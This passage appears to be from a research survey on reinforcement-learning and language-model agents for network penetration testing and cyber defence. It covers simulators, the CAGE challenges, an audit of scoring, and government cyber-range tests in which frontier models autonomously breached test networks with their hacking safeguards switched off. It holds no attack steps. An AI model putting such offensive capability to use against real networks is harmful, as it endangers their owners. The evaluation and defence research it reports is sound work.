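After each action, the agent sees only that action's direct result. If it scans one host and then another, the second observation does not include what the first scan found, so an agent without memory cannot use those findings to choose its next action.

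All five agents in the comparison learn with PPO and differ in what they remember:

- **Plain PPO** sees only the latest observation.
- **Frame stacking** shows the agent a fixed number of recent observations together. The researchers tried between 4 and 32.
- **Added history** places a running record of everything found so far next to the latest observation.
- **LSTM** (long short-term memory) is a neural network that learns to compress past observations into a summary, which it updates at each step.
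- **Transformer-XL** is a neural network that learns which past observations to consult.

Each observation is a grid of numbers, with a 1 wherever the agent has found something, such as a particular service on a particular host. In each cell, the running record keeps the larger of its old value and the new observation's value, so a 1 stays there for the rest of the episode. The agent still needs the latest observation because the record alone would often look the same after different actions.

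Simon and colleagues gave every method 250 trials to find good training settings. They then trained each one five times for 5 million steps and tested it on newly generated networks.

| Method | Steps until learning levelled off | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | About 4 million | Spread its choices across all types of action and took by far the most steps |
| Frame stacking | About 4 million | Tried ways in one after another, but used scans to choose how to raise privileges |
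| Added history | About 1 million | Scanned first, then chose an attempt that fitted |
| LSTM | About 4 million | Scanned, but needed almost twice as many steps as the best methods |
| Transformer-XL | About 2 million | Never scanned and tried everything in turn |

The agent with added history earned the most reward and learned fastest. Agents using frame stacking or Transformer-XL finished in a similar number of steps, about 15 to 20, but earned less. This can happen because, as calculated earlier, guessing and scanning take the same number of actions but lose different amounts of reward. Counting steps alone would not have distinguished an agent that investigates a network from one that tries every option.

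The simple record probably did so well because software on a simulated host never changes during an episode, so anything the agent has found remains true. The record therefore comes close to the true state as the agent explores, whereas the LSTM and Transformer-XL have to learn from rewards alone which facts to keep.

On a real network, an administrator might patch a service or shut down a host during a test. Entries in the record cannot change from 1 back to 0, so it would keep showing a weakness that no longer exists. The record also uses 0 both for software that a scan found to be absent and for software the agent has never looked for. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that handmade records could become brittle on changing networks, and that the methods might rank differently on networks of more than 20 hosts.

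The researchers also tested how much the regenerated networks mattered. They trained one added-history agent on four fixed networks, one of each size, and another on new networks every time. The agent trained on fixed networks averaged a reward of 195 on those four, but did very badly on 100 new ones. The other averaged 167 on both familiar and new networks. An agent that has memorised a network can skip the scans, which is probably why the agent trained on fixed networks had the higher training score.

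Even on new networks, every method except LSTM did best when there were exactly seven hosts. The researchers attribute this to the network generator, which always puts the seventh host in the same place, so agents could learn to aim for it as a shortcut.

### Faster training and larger networks

RL agents need millions of practice steps, and NASim runs on ordinary processors, which limits how many steps researchers can run. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the simulator to run on a graphics processor (GPU), where the agents also learn. Thousands of simulated networks can run in parallel, without the delay of passing data between processors.

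NASimJax ran 4,096 networks in parallel and reached 4 million training steps per second, up to 80 times as fast as NASim. This speed made it possible to train agents on networks of 16, 26 and 40 hosts. An agent on the 40-host networks has 640 possible actions, compared with 96 in StochNASim.

The added speed did not make the agents effective on the largest networks. The team compared PPO with PQN, a form of Q-learning designed to run in parallel. The two did about equally well on networks of 16 and 26 hosts. On networks of 40 hosts, after a billion training steps, PQN took over all the sensitive hosts in about 37% of test networks and PPO in about 15%. The team considers neither rate high enough to show a meaningful policy.

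These tests used new networks that resembled the training ones. To see whether policies also transfer to less familiar networks, the researchers varied the chance that any two subnets are connected. When connections are sparse, parts of the network are out of reach, so the attack is usually shorter. The researchers trained each agent at one connection density and tested it at five, without further training.

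On networks of 16 hosts, the training density made little difference. On networks of 26 and 40 hosts, agents that trained on the sparsest networks did best at every density, including on networks much denser than any they had trained on. The team attributes this to sparse networks offering many short, achievable attacks from which an agent can learn the basics. An agent that starts on dense networks rarely succeeds, so it gets little useful feedback.

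Training on dense networks worked much better when the researchers controlled which networks the agent practised on. The usual approach, *domain randomisation*, generates a new random network for each episode. *Prioritised level replay* also brings back earlier networks on which the agent seems to have the most left to learn. On 26-host networks, LSTM agents trained at the highest density solved about 19% of test networks with domain randomisation and over 90% with replay. A third method, ACCEL, makes small changes to the networks it replays, and it also passed 90% on 26 hosts. On the densest 40-host networks, two versions of replay solved about 72% and 55%, but ACCEL solved only about 31%, since a network that is far too hard usually remains so after a small change.

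The NASimJax results also qualify the earlier finding about memory. All of these agents had the running record of past observations, and adding an LSTM raised the success rate in almost every setting. A learned memory can apparently help on larger networks, given far more training. But no agent had an LSTM without the record, so the result does not contradict the finding that the record is better when an agent has only one of them.

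Two features of the set-up make the task easier than a real test. The generator adds weaknesses where needed so that every network has a solution, so an agent never has to decide that a network is secure and stop. The researchers also block attempts that do not match a host's software, which saves training time but may reveal some of what the agent is supposed to discover by scanning.

The transfer results cover changes in how subnets are connected, but not in the number of hosts or how common vulnerable software is, which stayed the same between training and testing. NASimJax also has no defender and does not score stealth. The paper leaves open whether the policies would work on real networks, or on emulations such as NASimEmu and PenGym, which connect NASim to virtual machines.

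### Language models on cyber ranges

A general language model can attack a network without such training. Like the language-model planners for incident response, it writes its own actions, in this case commands for software tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that a model has to work through by itself.

One range, called The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The AI Security Institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second.

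The institute had planted a weak route for those models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports on a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. This range, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The table shows the results for three OpenAI models, with times and costs reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

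| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The institute had spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for longer.

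Besides applying known techniques, the Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do on its ranges before. A NASim agent could not do this because it can only choose from a fixed list of actions.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several test conditions that favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began with a foothold.

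The result is therefore strong evidence that these models can find their own way through a hardened network from a partial foothold. It is weaker evidence that they can break in from outside, and it does not show whether they could avoid an alert defender. In the next version, the institute plans to test attacks that start from outside separately from those that start with a foothold. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

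Other tests showed a similar jump between model generations. The security company Irregular gives models complete attack scenarios that require planning and recovery from failures. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate was 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in a separate set of tasks that involve finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware.

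The Astra models were not trained by RL on a network simulator, so their success is not evidence that training in NASim or CyberBattleSim produces capable attackers. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the attack skills of language models as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

No published test compares reinforcement learning agents and language models on the same network, but their abilities appear to differ greatly. The NASimJax agents often failed on simulated networks of 40 hosts, even though a solution was guaranteed to exist and every possible action was listed for them. The Astra models succeeded in every completed run on a network where nobody had planted a solution. Language models are much more useful to an owner who wants to find weaknesses in a real system.

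Small agents are still faster and cheaper to run. At its median cost and time per attack, GPT-6.2 Astra would take 21 months and about $168,000 to run a thousand attacks one after another. A NASimJax agent can practise on thousands of networks at once, at millions of steps per second. Training a defender against an attacker that keeps learning takes a very large number of games, so a small agent in a fast simulator is still far more practical for that purpose.

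## What do simulator scores say about defending a real network?

A fast simulator makes it practical to train a defender, but a high score in simulation matters to a network's owner only if it predicts good performance on a real network. Researchers mostly compare defenders in the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions that use the CybORG simulator. Entrants submit a defender, and the organisers run it against attackers that follow fixed rules.

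### The second CAGE challenge

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE 2, in which one agent defends a small company network that supports a factory. The network's 13 hosts are split into three subnets, which hold users' machines, the servers that support them, and the operational machines. The attacker starts with full control of one user's machine and tries to reach and disrupt the operational server. It takes over each new machine in the same four stages as a NASim agent, from discovery to full control.

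At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can wait or scan the whole network, or it can choose one host and analyse it, remove malicious processes, restore it, or set up one of eight kinds of decoy. Removing processes works only until the attacker gains full control, so the defender has little time to use it. Restoring works later too, but carries a penalty. The reward at each step is:

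reward = −0.1 × H − S − R − 10 × D

H is the number of ordinary hosts the attacker fully controls, not counting the one where it started, and S is the number of servers it fully controls. R is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and D is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server.

These weights strongly favour restoring servers over ordinary hosts. Restoring either one loses the defender 1 point. A restored server saves 1 point per step, so the defender recovers that loss in one step. An ordinary host saves only 0.1 per step, so recovery takes ten steps unless restoring it also stops the attacker from spreading. With fewer than ten steps left, a defender that maximises its score may leave that host compromised.

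The informed attacker mentioned earlier is called B-line, and the one that has to explore is called Meander. A third attacker, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether the defender can tell there is no threat.

Kiely and colleagues evaluated 16 submitted defenders and found that hierarchical ones worked best. In a typical hierarchical defender, a selector identifies which attacker is present and switches to a policy trained against it. Over 100 steps, one such entry lost about 14 points against B-line and 17 against Meander. Two entries that used a single PPO policy lost about 17 and 30 points against B-line, and each lost 22 or 23 against Meander.

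This design suits a competition with two known attackers. A real intruder may behave like neither of them, and the selector would then have no suitable policy to choose.

The original simulator also had faults. *CybORG++* (2024), which presents a corrected version, reports that several defender actions did not work as intended and that only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty. On some hosts, the defender's observations often missed a break-in. A defender trained in the original may therefore have learned habits that help only in a simulator with those faults.

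### The fourth challenge and its reference defenders

CAGE 4 has a larger network and a team of five defending agents. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) describes the network as a headquarters, two deployed networks and a contractor's network. Four agents each guard one zone of a deployed network, and the fifth guards all three zones of the headquarters. The attacker starts in the contractor's network and always keeps a foothold there. Simulated users work throughout the network and occasionally let the attacker into a new zone by opening a phishing email.

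An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases. The phases differ in which zones can communicate and whose work matters most. In the last phase, only tasks in the second deployed network have high priority, according to *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025).

The team shares one reward and loses points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker completes a disruptive action. Unlike in CAGE 2, the team loses no points for a compromised machine until it leads to disruption. Restoring a machine takes five time steps, removing malicious processes takes three, and analysing a machine or setting up a decoy takes two.

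The standard attacker picks a host and draws an action from a table of probabilities for that host's condition. For example, once it fully controls a host in a subnet it has already searched, it is equally likely to attack the operation the host supports or to degrade the services users need.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert have become the usual defenders to compare against because their developers released both the code and the trained policies. KEEP represents the network as a graph of connected items, such as machines, files and ports, and trains a neural network on this graph with a form of PPO. H-MARL Expert divides the defender's job among three learned policies and uses an expert-designed rule to select which one acts. KEEP finished fifth of 14 in the competition, but none of the four teams above it released its code. H-MARL Expert came out after the competition.

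### What a CAGE 4 score includes

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited the simulator and both defenders and reproduced the published scores. Over four runs of 100 episodes each, KEEP averaged −191.34 (published score −193.68) and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34 (published score −129.53). For scale, a team that does nothing scores −6,592.68.

The audit also found that if an agent receives a new order while still carrying out an earlier one, the simulator drops the new order without an error message. The simulator deducts one point from the team's score for every order to restore a machine, including dropped ones. The challenge's reward tables do not list this penalty, and the standard observations do not show when an agent is busy.

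KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their own code checks whether an agent is busy. Rice and colleagues switched those checks off to measure the effect. The table shows average scores over the same 100 scenarios, so the first row differs slightly from the four-run averages above.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Score with the check** | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| **Score without the check** | −286.90 | −282.41 |
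| **Restore charges with the check** | 77.46 | 37.20 |

H-MARL Expert's loss more than doubled, although the simulator carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes. The whole increase came from penalties for orders that had no effect. A new defender built on the standard observations could therefore score much worse than a rival that protects the network equally well.

A penalty for restoring a machine is reasonable in itself, but this one makes up 41% of KEEP's loss and accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Most of H-MARL Expert's apparent lead therefore comes from restoring machines less often, which avoids a penalty that the documentation leaves out.

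KEEP restores many machines needlessly. Only 45.6% of its restores were of machines that the attacker still held just before the restore finished. Choosing machines at random would have scored about 19%, the share of defended machines that the attacker held at any time. KEEP's figure rises to 71.6% if a restore counts as correct whenever there has been an alert about the machine since its last clean-up. Published accuracy figures are hard to compare unless researchers say which definition they used.

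The dropped orders also misled the auditors. They had built a scripted supervisor that could see which machines were compromised and order the defenders to restore them. Against a more damaging attacker, the supervisor recovered 49% of the added loss with KEEP but only 14% with H-MARL Expert, which suggested that a hierarchical defender was harder to direct. When the supervisor waited until each agent was free before giving it an order, it recovered 67% and 59%, and the remaining gap was too uncertain to support that conclusion.

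### How much of a score is chance

KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, so it can act differently when it faces the same scenario twice. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate the scenarios, but not those the defender uses to choose its actions. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 scenarios and found that its random choices accounted for 88.9% of the variance in episode scores, with differences between the scenarios accounting for the rest.

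Averaging over 100 episodes removes much of this noise but leaves a standard error of about 6.3 points. That is small enough to distinguish KEEP from H-MARL Expert, but if the scores of the competition's top two entries were as noisy as KEEP's, the 4.65-point gap between them would be too small to show which was better. Two runs of the same KEEP policy differed by as much as 14.9 points.

The randomness also helps KEEP. When the researchers made KEEP always take its most probable action, its score fell from −187.32 to −552.22. The scripted attacker doesn't learn, so it cannot have been exploiting a predictable defender. The score may have fallen because a defender without randomness can get stuck repeating an action that isn't working.

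Chance in training also affects the score. Rice and colleagues repaired several faults in KEEP's training program, including one that made the defender learn from a single network layout, and then trained the defender from scratch three times. The three versions scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, and only the last matched the released policy. Two were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may reflect how quickly each version learned. Even so, a team that trained its defender only once could have reported any of these scores for the same method.

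The auditors also read five published tables that compare CAGE 4 defenders or attackers. None fully identified the trained policies, the random sampling, the scoring rule and the attacker, all of which a reader needs to compare two scores. The audit covers only CAGE 4 and two defenders, so it doesn't show that other simulators have the same faults.

### A more damaging attacker

Rice and colleagues also wrote an attacker that concentrates on disruption. It has the same actions as the standard attacker but chooses them with different probabilities. When the standard attacker controls a machine in a subnet it has not yet searched, it searches half the time. In the same situation, the new attacker searches 5% of the time and otherwise disrupts. It also moves to full control sooner and often returns to machines it already holds.

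KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136.43 to −842.76, so both defenders lost about six times as much as before.

Any defender will lose more points to a more damaging attacker, so poor learning does not explain all of this increase. But the audit's figures imply that a simple rule with access to the true state of the network would lose only about 275 points to the same attacker. A better-informed defender could therefore have avoided most of KEEP's loss.

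The result illustrates the difference between a test score and exploitability. The researchers wrote the new attacker by hand and did not search for the strategy that would hurt KEEP most, so a worst-case attacker could do even more damage. KEEP also lost between about 99 and 206 points against eight other scripted attackers. A defender's score against the standard attacker is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against a different one, even when both attackers have the same actions available.

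### How rewards change what a defender learns

The choice of rewards also affects what a defender learns to protect. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared the detailed rewards common in this field with much simpler ones. They used MiniCAGE, a corrected and faster version of CAGE 2, and Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator in which they arranged between 2 and 50 machines in a line. For each reward and setting, they trained 25 agents and tested each in 1,000 episodes.

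Comparing rewards requires a measure that does not depend on any of them. Bates and colleagues recorded the largest number of machines compromised at any one time during each step. This includes break-ins that the defender cleans up before the step ends, which an end-of-step count would leave out. The table gives average results for PPO agents, and lower numbers are better.

| Reward | Yawning Titan: machines compromised | MiniCAGE: machines compromised | MiniCAGE: worst 5% of results | MiniCAGE: disruptions per episode |
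|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple positive** | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| **Simple positive and negative** | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| **Simple negative** | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |
| **Detailed** | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

The simple positive reward in Yawning Titan is +1 for each step on which no machine is compromised. MiniCAGE's attacker always holds one user's machine, so the defender there earns the reward by confining the attacker to users' machines. The simple negative reward is −1 when the attacker has taken every machine or, in MiniCAGE, disrupted the operational server. The detailed reward in MiniCAGE is the standard CAGE 2 formula.

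A simple positive reward works well because the network starts out secure, so the agent collects the reward from the beginning and learns to keep it. A simple negative reward gives the defender less to learn from as it improves, because it incurs the penalty less and less often.

Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards that directly express the defender's goal. The Yawning Titan results strongly support this, but the MiniCAGE results are mixed. In MiniCAGE, the simple positive reward reduced the average number of compromised machines only from 1.41 to 1.29. The attacker gained full control of a machine in the middle subnet 1.31 times per episode, compared with 21.80 under the detailed reward. However, the simple reward's worst results were worse than the detailed reward's, and the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often. An owner who cares most about keeping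 the factory running might therefore still prefer the detailed reward.

The measure also leaves out disruption to users. In the Yawning Titan tests where the attacker always moved first, agents trained with either of the two rewards that include a positive part restored a machine at all 100 steps. This gave the best possible result in the simulator, but constant restoration would be unacceptable on most real networks. In MiniCAGE, by contrast, agents trained with simple rewards restored machines less often than those trained with the standard reward, even though their rewards did not penalise restoring.

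### Language models on CAGE 4

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in the same simulator. A program translates each agent's observation into text, and the model replies with an action and a reason for it. The model needs no training in the simulator, and a human operator can read its reasons.

Each agent in CAGE 4 can send the others one byte per step, and the challenge doesn't specify what the byte means. Castro and colleagues used five bits to report which agents' networks were the source of malicious activity, two for how badly the sender's own network was compromised, and one for whether the sender was busy. Both the language models and a retrained version of KEEP used this code.

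KEEP earned a higher reward than a team of only language models. It was also about 104 times faster, taking 45 seconds per experiment compared with 4,705 seconds for GPT-4o-mini, the fastest language model tested. In a mixed team of one language model and four KEEP agents, OpenAI's o3-mini earned the most reward but was the slowest.

Three features of this comparison favoured KEEP. The language models were small models from 2024 and early 2025, and far stronger ones now exist. The researchers deliberately did not tune the models' instructions to the game's reward or mention the reward, whereas KEEP had trained on it. The researchers also left out the option to wait, to keep the models active.

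This last choice probably wasted many orders. Castro and colleagues grouped 499 of a model's decisions by the reasons it gave. In one group of 101, the model's stated reasons included that it was still setting up a decoy, but it ordered an analysis anyway. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator drops such orders. The models also depended on clear definitions. Before the researchers explained the "remove" action, one model interpreted it as disconnecting a machine rather than deleting malicious processes.

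Each test covered only two episodes, which is very few given how much KEEP's results vary by chance. The comparison is good evidence that a small trained policy chooses actions much faster, but weak evidence about which kind of defender protects a network better today.

### What real time demands

The difference in speed may matter less on a real network than in a simulator. Castro and colleagues' experiments had 1,000 steps, so the language-model team took just under five seconds per step. Rice and colleagues say intrusions spread between machines within minutes, so a decision that takes a few seconds may be fast enough for defence, though it would be much too slow for training.

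Action duration is harder to deal with. In CAGE 2 every action finishes within one step, so a mistake delays the defender very little, whereas in CAGE 4 an agent that restores the wrong machine can do nothing else for five steps. This is a particular risk for the headquarters agent, which guards three zones alone.

Long actions also make it harder to learn which decision led to which reward. KEEP's training program skips the steps on which an agent is busy and adds the rewards from those steps to the agent's next decision. That next decision therefore gets some of the reward or penalty for restoring a machine. A standard remedy is to credit those rewards to the action that was under way, which Rice and colleagues suggest for KEEP but did not test.

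Real attackers don't take turns with defenders. Most simulators fix who moves first in each step, and an agent can learn to rely on that order. Bates and colleagues tested this in Yawning Titan by making the order random, so that the attacker could sometimes act twice before the defender responded. The average number of compromised machines rose from 0.90 to 4.50 for agents trained with the reward that had positive and negative parts, and from 5.65 to 13.24 for those trained with the detailed reward.

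Alerts may also arrive too late or not at all. A simulator can hide this problem by giving the agent information that no monitoring tool could supply, such as a list of compromised hosts. Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, call such information "magic" observations. An agent that depends on it cannot work the same way on a real network.

Training on the real network would avoid these differences, but it would take far too long with ordinary methods. According to a comment in KEEP's training program, learning levels off at around 50,000 episodes, or 25 million steps. If each step took five seconds, training would require almost four years of trial and error on a working network.

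### Learning with fewer trials

Du and Kiekintveld (2026) try to reduce the number of real trials in *FOE-Dreamer* by having the defender practise mostly in its own predictions. They use "operational networks" in the paper's title to mean an emulated network. Unlike the defender in Hammar and Stadler's stopping game, FOE-Dreamer learns directly from the emulation, without a separate simulator.

The network has eight machines, and simulated users browse websites, transfer files and query a database. Every five seconds the defender receives alert counts and a few other signals. It can isolate or reboot a machine, increase its logging, set up a decoy, or wait. Training repeats four stages:

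1. The current defender plays one episode of 100 steps in each of eight copies of the network.
2. The system uses the recorded data to improve its *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next.
3. The defender plays many short imagined episodes inside the world model.
4. The system adjusts the policy to earn more reward in those imagined episodes.

The world model keeps separate descriptions of what the defender can control and what users are doing. This is meant to stop the agent from attributing a burst of alerts to its own action when users caused it. A third component summarises the attacker's recent behaviour, because different attackers call for different responses. One scripted attacker withdraws when it suspects a decoy, so decoys work well against it. The other often carries on, so the defender has to contain it another way.

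Training took three days. At about eight minutes per episode, the eight copies could have played at most about 4,100 episodes, or 410,000 steps. The table compares the resulting defender with Rainbow and IQN, two RL methods without a world model, and with a rule based on standard advice about decoys. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Defender | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
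| **FOE-Dreamer** | −48 | −38 |
| **FOE-Dreamer with a single description for users and defender** | −62 | −48 |
| **The same, also without the attacker component** | −78 | −58 |
| **Rainbow** | −102 | −76 |
| **IQN** | −118 | −84 |
| **Fixed rule** | −138 | −88 |
| **No action** | −178 | −285 |

FOE-Dreamer lost about half as many points as Rainbow. A plain world model accounts for nearly half of this improvement (third row), and the two additions account for the rest.

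FOE-Dreamer had an advantage over Rainbow and IQN because it received the attacker's true actions and targets during training, so that it could learn to predict them. It didn't need this information afterwards, but a defender learning on a live network would never have it. The method also used eight identical copies of the network. An organisation with only one copy would need up to 24 days to play the same number of episodes.

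The emulation exposed some timing problems that a simple simulator would miss. Isolating a machine took less than a second, but rebooting one took two to six seconds, so a reboot could outlast the five seconds between observations. One way for the attacker to gain full control produced no alert until a scheduled task next ran, so no defender could detect it before then. FOE-Dreamer also sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting machines while it was unsure which attacker it faced, which disrupted users unnecessarily.

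The defender faced the same two scripted attackers in training and testing, so the results do not show how it would handle a new attacker or one that adapts. Du and Kiekintveld also caution that training for a production network might take more than three days. Still, their result is evidence that a defender can learn from hundreds of thousands of steps with real software, rather than tens of millions in a simulator.

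### From simulation to production

Few researchers have moved a trained defender from a simulator to a more realistic system. Du and Kiekintveld cite a 2021 report on CybORG in which policies trained in simulation succeeded only 66% of the time in the matching emulation. Hicks and colleagues mention a UK defence programme that had some success transferring an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware, though the transfer took a lot of engineering work.

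Making the virtual network more realistic would solve only part of the problem. Hicks and colleagues distinguish between how closely the virtual network resembles the real one and how well the learning task represents the defender's job. An agent trained on a perfect copy of a company's network would still defend it poorly if the agent lacked important actions or its rewards favoured the wrong outcome.

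CAGE 2 is an example of this second problem, because its defender cannot isolate a machine, a standard way to contain an intrusion. In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) added actions for isolating, reconnecting and patching machines, and removed the decoys. A PPO agent learned roughly equivalent policies in the original and modified simulators, which shows that the more realistic task is still learnable. The researchers did not test the agent outside the simulator.

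Tholl and colleagues say that operators do not use agents trained in CybORG or similar simulators on working networks. The main reason they give is that simulators do not match real conditions, where neither side has to follow fixed rules or choose from a short list of actions. Rice and colleagues also know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. A company could be using one without saying so, but there is no public evidence of how well such a defender performs.

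Companies already use playbooks, which are fixed instructions that automatically isolate or rebuild a machine when a known warning sign appears. A learned defender would therefore have to do better than these playbooks, and the CAGE scores do not measure whether it does.

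## Why is acting on incomplete observations hard?

A playbook that isolates a machine at a known warning sign responds to every such warning in the same way, but the latest warning is often not enough to choose the right action. In the earlier example of a single host, one spike in alerts raised the belief in an intrusion from 1% to 11%, and a second raised it to 59%. A defender that sees only the latest reading must respond to both spikes in the same way, so it either restores a host that is probably clean after the first or ignores a probable intrusion after the second.

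An agent can base each action on its *history*, meaning everything it has seen and done so far, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, counts them for a problem with two actions and two observations. There are 64 possible histories after three steps and 1,048,576 after ten. A policy needs an action for every possible history. Counting only policies without randomness, there are about 2 million for three steps, and the number for ten steps has more than 105,000 digits. Agents therefore work with a compressed version of their history.

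### Three ways to remember

*Frame stacking* shows an agent its last few observations together. Researchers first used it for Atari video games, where a few consecutive images are enough to show which way something is moving. But the oldest observation always drops out, however important it is. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) illustrates this with a maze where the agent sees a cue at one end of a corridor and needs it at a junction at the other end. For a corridor of length L, the agent has to keep L + 2 observations. If it must first find the cue, that number is enough only if it already moves optimally, because an agent that is still learning may wander and lose the cue before reaching the junction. The paper instead lets the agent learn which observation to discard.

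Hammar and Stadler's test network uses 30-second time steps, so a window of 32 observations would cover only 16 minutes. An agent with that window would soon lose the first alert of an intrusion that lasts for days.

Giving an agent a long enough window of past measurements doesn't guarantee that it will use them. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) compared PPO agents that saw only the latest measurement with agents that saw the last 32, which contained enough information to estimate the hidden state. After 10 million training steps, the two kinds of agent did equally well. A training setting that controls how far the agent relies on its own estimates of future reward did affect the results. The paper also found that the benefit of stacking past measurements varied between implementations, so the experiment is a reason for caution but doesn't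 rule out the method.

A *recurrent network*, such as an LSTM, keeps a running summary instead of a window, so an early alert can stay in it indefinitely. But the summary has a limited size, and the agent has to learn from rewards what to keep. If an alert becomes important only 200 steps later, training has to connect a late reward with what the network stored when the alert arrived. An operator also cannot easily tell what the network has stored.

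An *explicit belief*, like the one in the single-host example, keeps all the information the agent needs if the model used to compute it is correct and the opponent's strategy is fixed. When two histories lead to the same belief, the same action is best after both, so the agent can treat the belief as the state of an ordinary MDP.

The drawbacks are that someone has to supply the probabilities for Bayes' rule and that the belief can become enormous. If each machine is either clean or compromised, a belief about the 13 machines in CAGE 2 has 2¹³, or 8,192, entries. With 64 machines, it has about 18 billion billion. Researchers can track each machine separately, but this ignores how one compromised machine endangers others. They can also use a *particle belief*, which is a manageable collection of guesses about the hidden state. Guesses that explain the latest observation well gain weight.

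*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compared particle beliefs with frame stacking. In one task, with a window of 160 observations, three of the five stacking agents solved every episode. The other two always went to the same end, which was right about half the time. The paper notes that the comparison favoured the belief agents because they started each episode with a fully formed belief, while the stacking agents started with an empty history.

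The same paper gives a useful check on whether a task needs memory. A handwritten rule that moved toward the nearest signal in the latest observation reached all five targets in each of 300 test episodes. On two harder tasks, where the strength and spread of the signals mattered, the rule was right only 8% and 19% of the time, no better than guessing. A complicated memory is therefore worth having only when a simple rule fails.

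### How often researchers overlook hidden information

Many security researchers use none of these methods when they should. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning, meaning RL with neural networks, to security. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for 11 methodological pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8.

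One of the pitfalls is treating a problem with hidden information as if the agent could see everything. This pitfall was clearly present in 20 papers (30.3%) and partly present in another 20 (30.3%). In eight of those 40, the researchers acknowledged the pitfall but did not address it. The remaining 26 papers either dealt with hidden information or studied a task where it did not arise.

These percentages describe security research in general. Only seven of the papers are about automated network defence and six about penetration testing, while 15 are about intrusion detection. The review also left out multi-agent systems and purely game-theoretic work, which include much of the research that treats the attacker as a player.

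Designers can also accidentally hide information from an agent. McFadden and colleagues retrained a published agent that tests websites for weaknesses. The original design represented the agent's current test input with 47 features, but some different inputs had identical values for all 47, so the agent could not tell them apart. Adding six features separated these inputs.

| | Vulnerabilities found, average of 20 runs | 95% confidence interval |
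|---|---|---|
| **Merged states** | 75.2% | 59.4–90.9% |
| **Separate states** | 85.3% | 76.7–94.0% |

The researchers describe this as a significant improvement, but the confidence intervals overlap. A rough calculation from those intervals puts the true effect between a loss of 8 percentage points and a gain of 28. The test collection had 32 vulnerabilities, so the measured gain amounts to about three more vulnerabilities. Separating the states is still sensible because it takes almost no extra work and removes an obvious source of confusion, but the size of the benefit remains very uncertain.

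More information does not always produce a better agent, either. In another of the review's experiments, agents that could see the internal state of a malware detector did not reliably do better than agents that could not. The researchers attribute this to the task being hard to learn even with complete information.

### When the right belief depends on the attacker

So far the attacker has been part of the environment, with fixed habits that the defender's model can include. In Hammar and Stadler's stopping game, the attacker chooses when to break in. The defender's belief update therefore needs an extra term, π(a | s, b), which is the probability that the attacker takes action a when the state is s and the defender's belief is b:

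new belief in s′ ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a, d) × π(a | s, b) × old belief in s

Here d is the defender's last action, and the sum now runs over the attacker's possible actions as well as the old states. The defender knows d and the alert count o, and can estimate P and O from data on the network. But it cannot see a, so it has to assume something about π.

To see how much this assumption matters, suppose, as before, that a spike in alerts has probability 0.6 during an intrusion and 0.05 otherwise, and that the defender is certain there was no intrusion one step ago. The table gives the defender's new belief in an intrusion under two assumptions about the attacker.

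| Assumed chance that the attacker breaks in at each step | Belief after a spike | Belief after a quiet reading |
|---|---|---|
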